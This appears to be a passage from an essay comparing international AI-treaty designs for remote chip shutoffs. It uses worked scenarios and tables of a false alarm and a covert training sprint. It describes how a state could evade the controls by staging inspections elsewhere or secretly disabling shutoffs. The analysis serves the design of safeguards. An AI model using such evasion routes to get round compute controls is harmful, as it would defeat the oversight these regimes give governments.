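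Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought suggests countering this with better security, algorithms that work only at a large scale, and software designed to run badly on chips outside approved data centres. Hidden chips would also matter more under a freeze. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors would find all but about 1.5% of existing chips. The hidden share would stay at about 1.5% under a freeze, but would shrink to about 0.00015% if declared compute grew 10,000-fold and the hidden stock stayed the same.

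The two sides also differ on how dangerous the world would be without a treaty. Forethought reasons that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, making it 100 times faster can't make things much worse. But if the risk is 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion altogether, the extra compute could do enormous harm.

Limiting hardware looks clearly better if we consider only the stability of a breakdown. It may also be easier than building a secure shutoff, because Aarne and Petrie say governments could cap the total compute in data centres just by tracking the chip supply chain. It is much harder to tell whether limiting hardware would make AI safer overall, and Forethought itself isn't sure. MIRI's draft takes elements of both approaches. It restricts large training runs and research into better algorithms, but allows factories to keep making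 chips under supervision. If the draft's other limits collapsed, any chips built in the meantime would be available for a race.

### A false alarm and a breakout under two designs

In the earlier scenario, A's monitors report the odd electricity readings at night, three days after the trouble began, from sites that hold 5% of B's compute. The daily design has no baseline and no reserve. Every AI chip needs a message signed by both governments each day, and a chip without one stops 12 hours later on average.

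Under the graduated design, A can immediately slow the suspect sites to a tenth of their speed, and B has a day to admit inspectors. If B refuses, A can slow all of B's chips by the same amount. A complete stop requires a decision by A's cabinet, and it still leaves the baseline running and B with a 2% reserve. B can match each step A takes.

This is how the two designs might handle a broken cooling pump:

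| Day | Daily all-must-approve shutoff | Graduated shutoff with reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The pump fails | The pump fails |
| 3 | A's cabinet starts to argue | A slows the suspect sites, and B slows 5% of A's chips |
| 4 | A finds B's explanation unconvincing | Inspectors enter |
| 6 | A refuses to sign | Inspectors find the pump, and both sides restore full speed |
| 7 | B's chips have stopped, and B refuses to sign for A's | Normal work |
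| 8 | A's chips have stopped, and B admits inspectors | Normal work |
| 10 | Inspectors find the pump | Normal work |
| 11 | Both sides start signing again | Normal work |

Under the daily design, B loses four and a half days of all its AI computing, and A loses three and a half. Under the graduated design, each loses the equivalent of less than three hours of all its AI computing.

Now suppose that B is using its whole fleet for a sprint that would take 14 days:

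| Day | Daily all-must-approve shutoff | Graduated shutoff with reserves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | B starts its sprint | B starts its sprint |
| 3 | A's cabinet starts to argue | A slows the suspect sites, which barely affects the sprint |
| 4 | The sprint continues at full speed | B refuses inspectors, so A slows all of B's chips |
| 6 | A refuses to sign | A's cabinet orders a complete stop |
| 7 | B's chips have stopped after 6.5 days of progress | B's chips have stopped after 4.9 days of progress |
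| 8 | A's chips have stopped too | Both sides have their baseline services and reserves |

The graduated design stops B earlier because A doesn't need to be sure before it slows the chips. B could then continue on its 2% reserve, but would need about 20 more weeks. With a 10% reserve, it would need only six or seven.

The graduated design also makes hesitation less dangerous. Under the daily design, B finishes its sprint if A's cabinet argues for 11 days. Under the graduated one, B's chips would already be running at a tenth of their speed, and the sprint would last until about day 52 even if the cabinet never agreed on a complete stop. The drawback is that an honest B with military secrets in the building might refuse the inspectors and have chips slowed across its whole country.

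B could defeat the graduated design by cooperating with inspectors. It could let a pump fail at a few sites, admit the inspectors there and run its sprint everywhere else. On day 6 the inspectors would find that the pumps had really failed, A would restore full speed, and B would finish around day 14. A could prevent this by slowing all of B's research chips during every inspection. If those chips made up a third of B's fleet, B would lose about three-quarters of a day of its whole fleet's work in a false alarm, instead of a few hours.

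If B had secretly disabled the shutoffs on its own chips beforehand, neither design would stop the sprint. Under the daily design, B could also leave A with no working AI by refusing to sign for A's chips. Under the graduated design, A would still have its hospitals' systems and a small reserve for defending itself.
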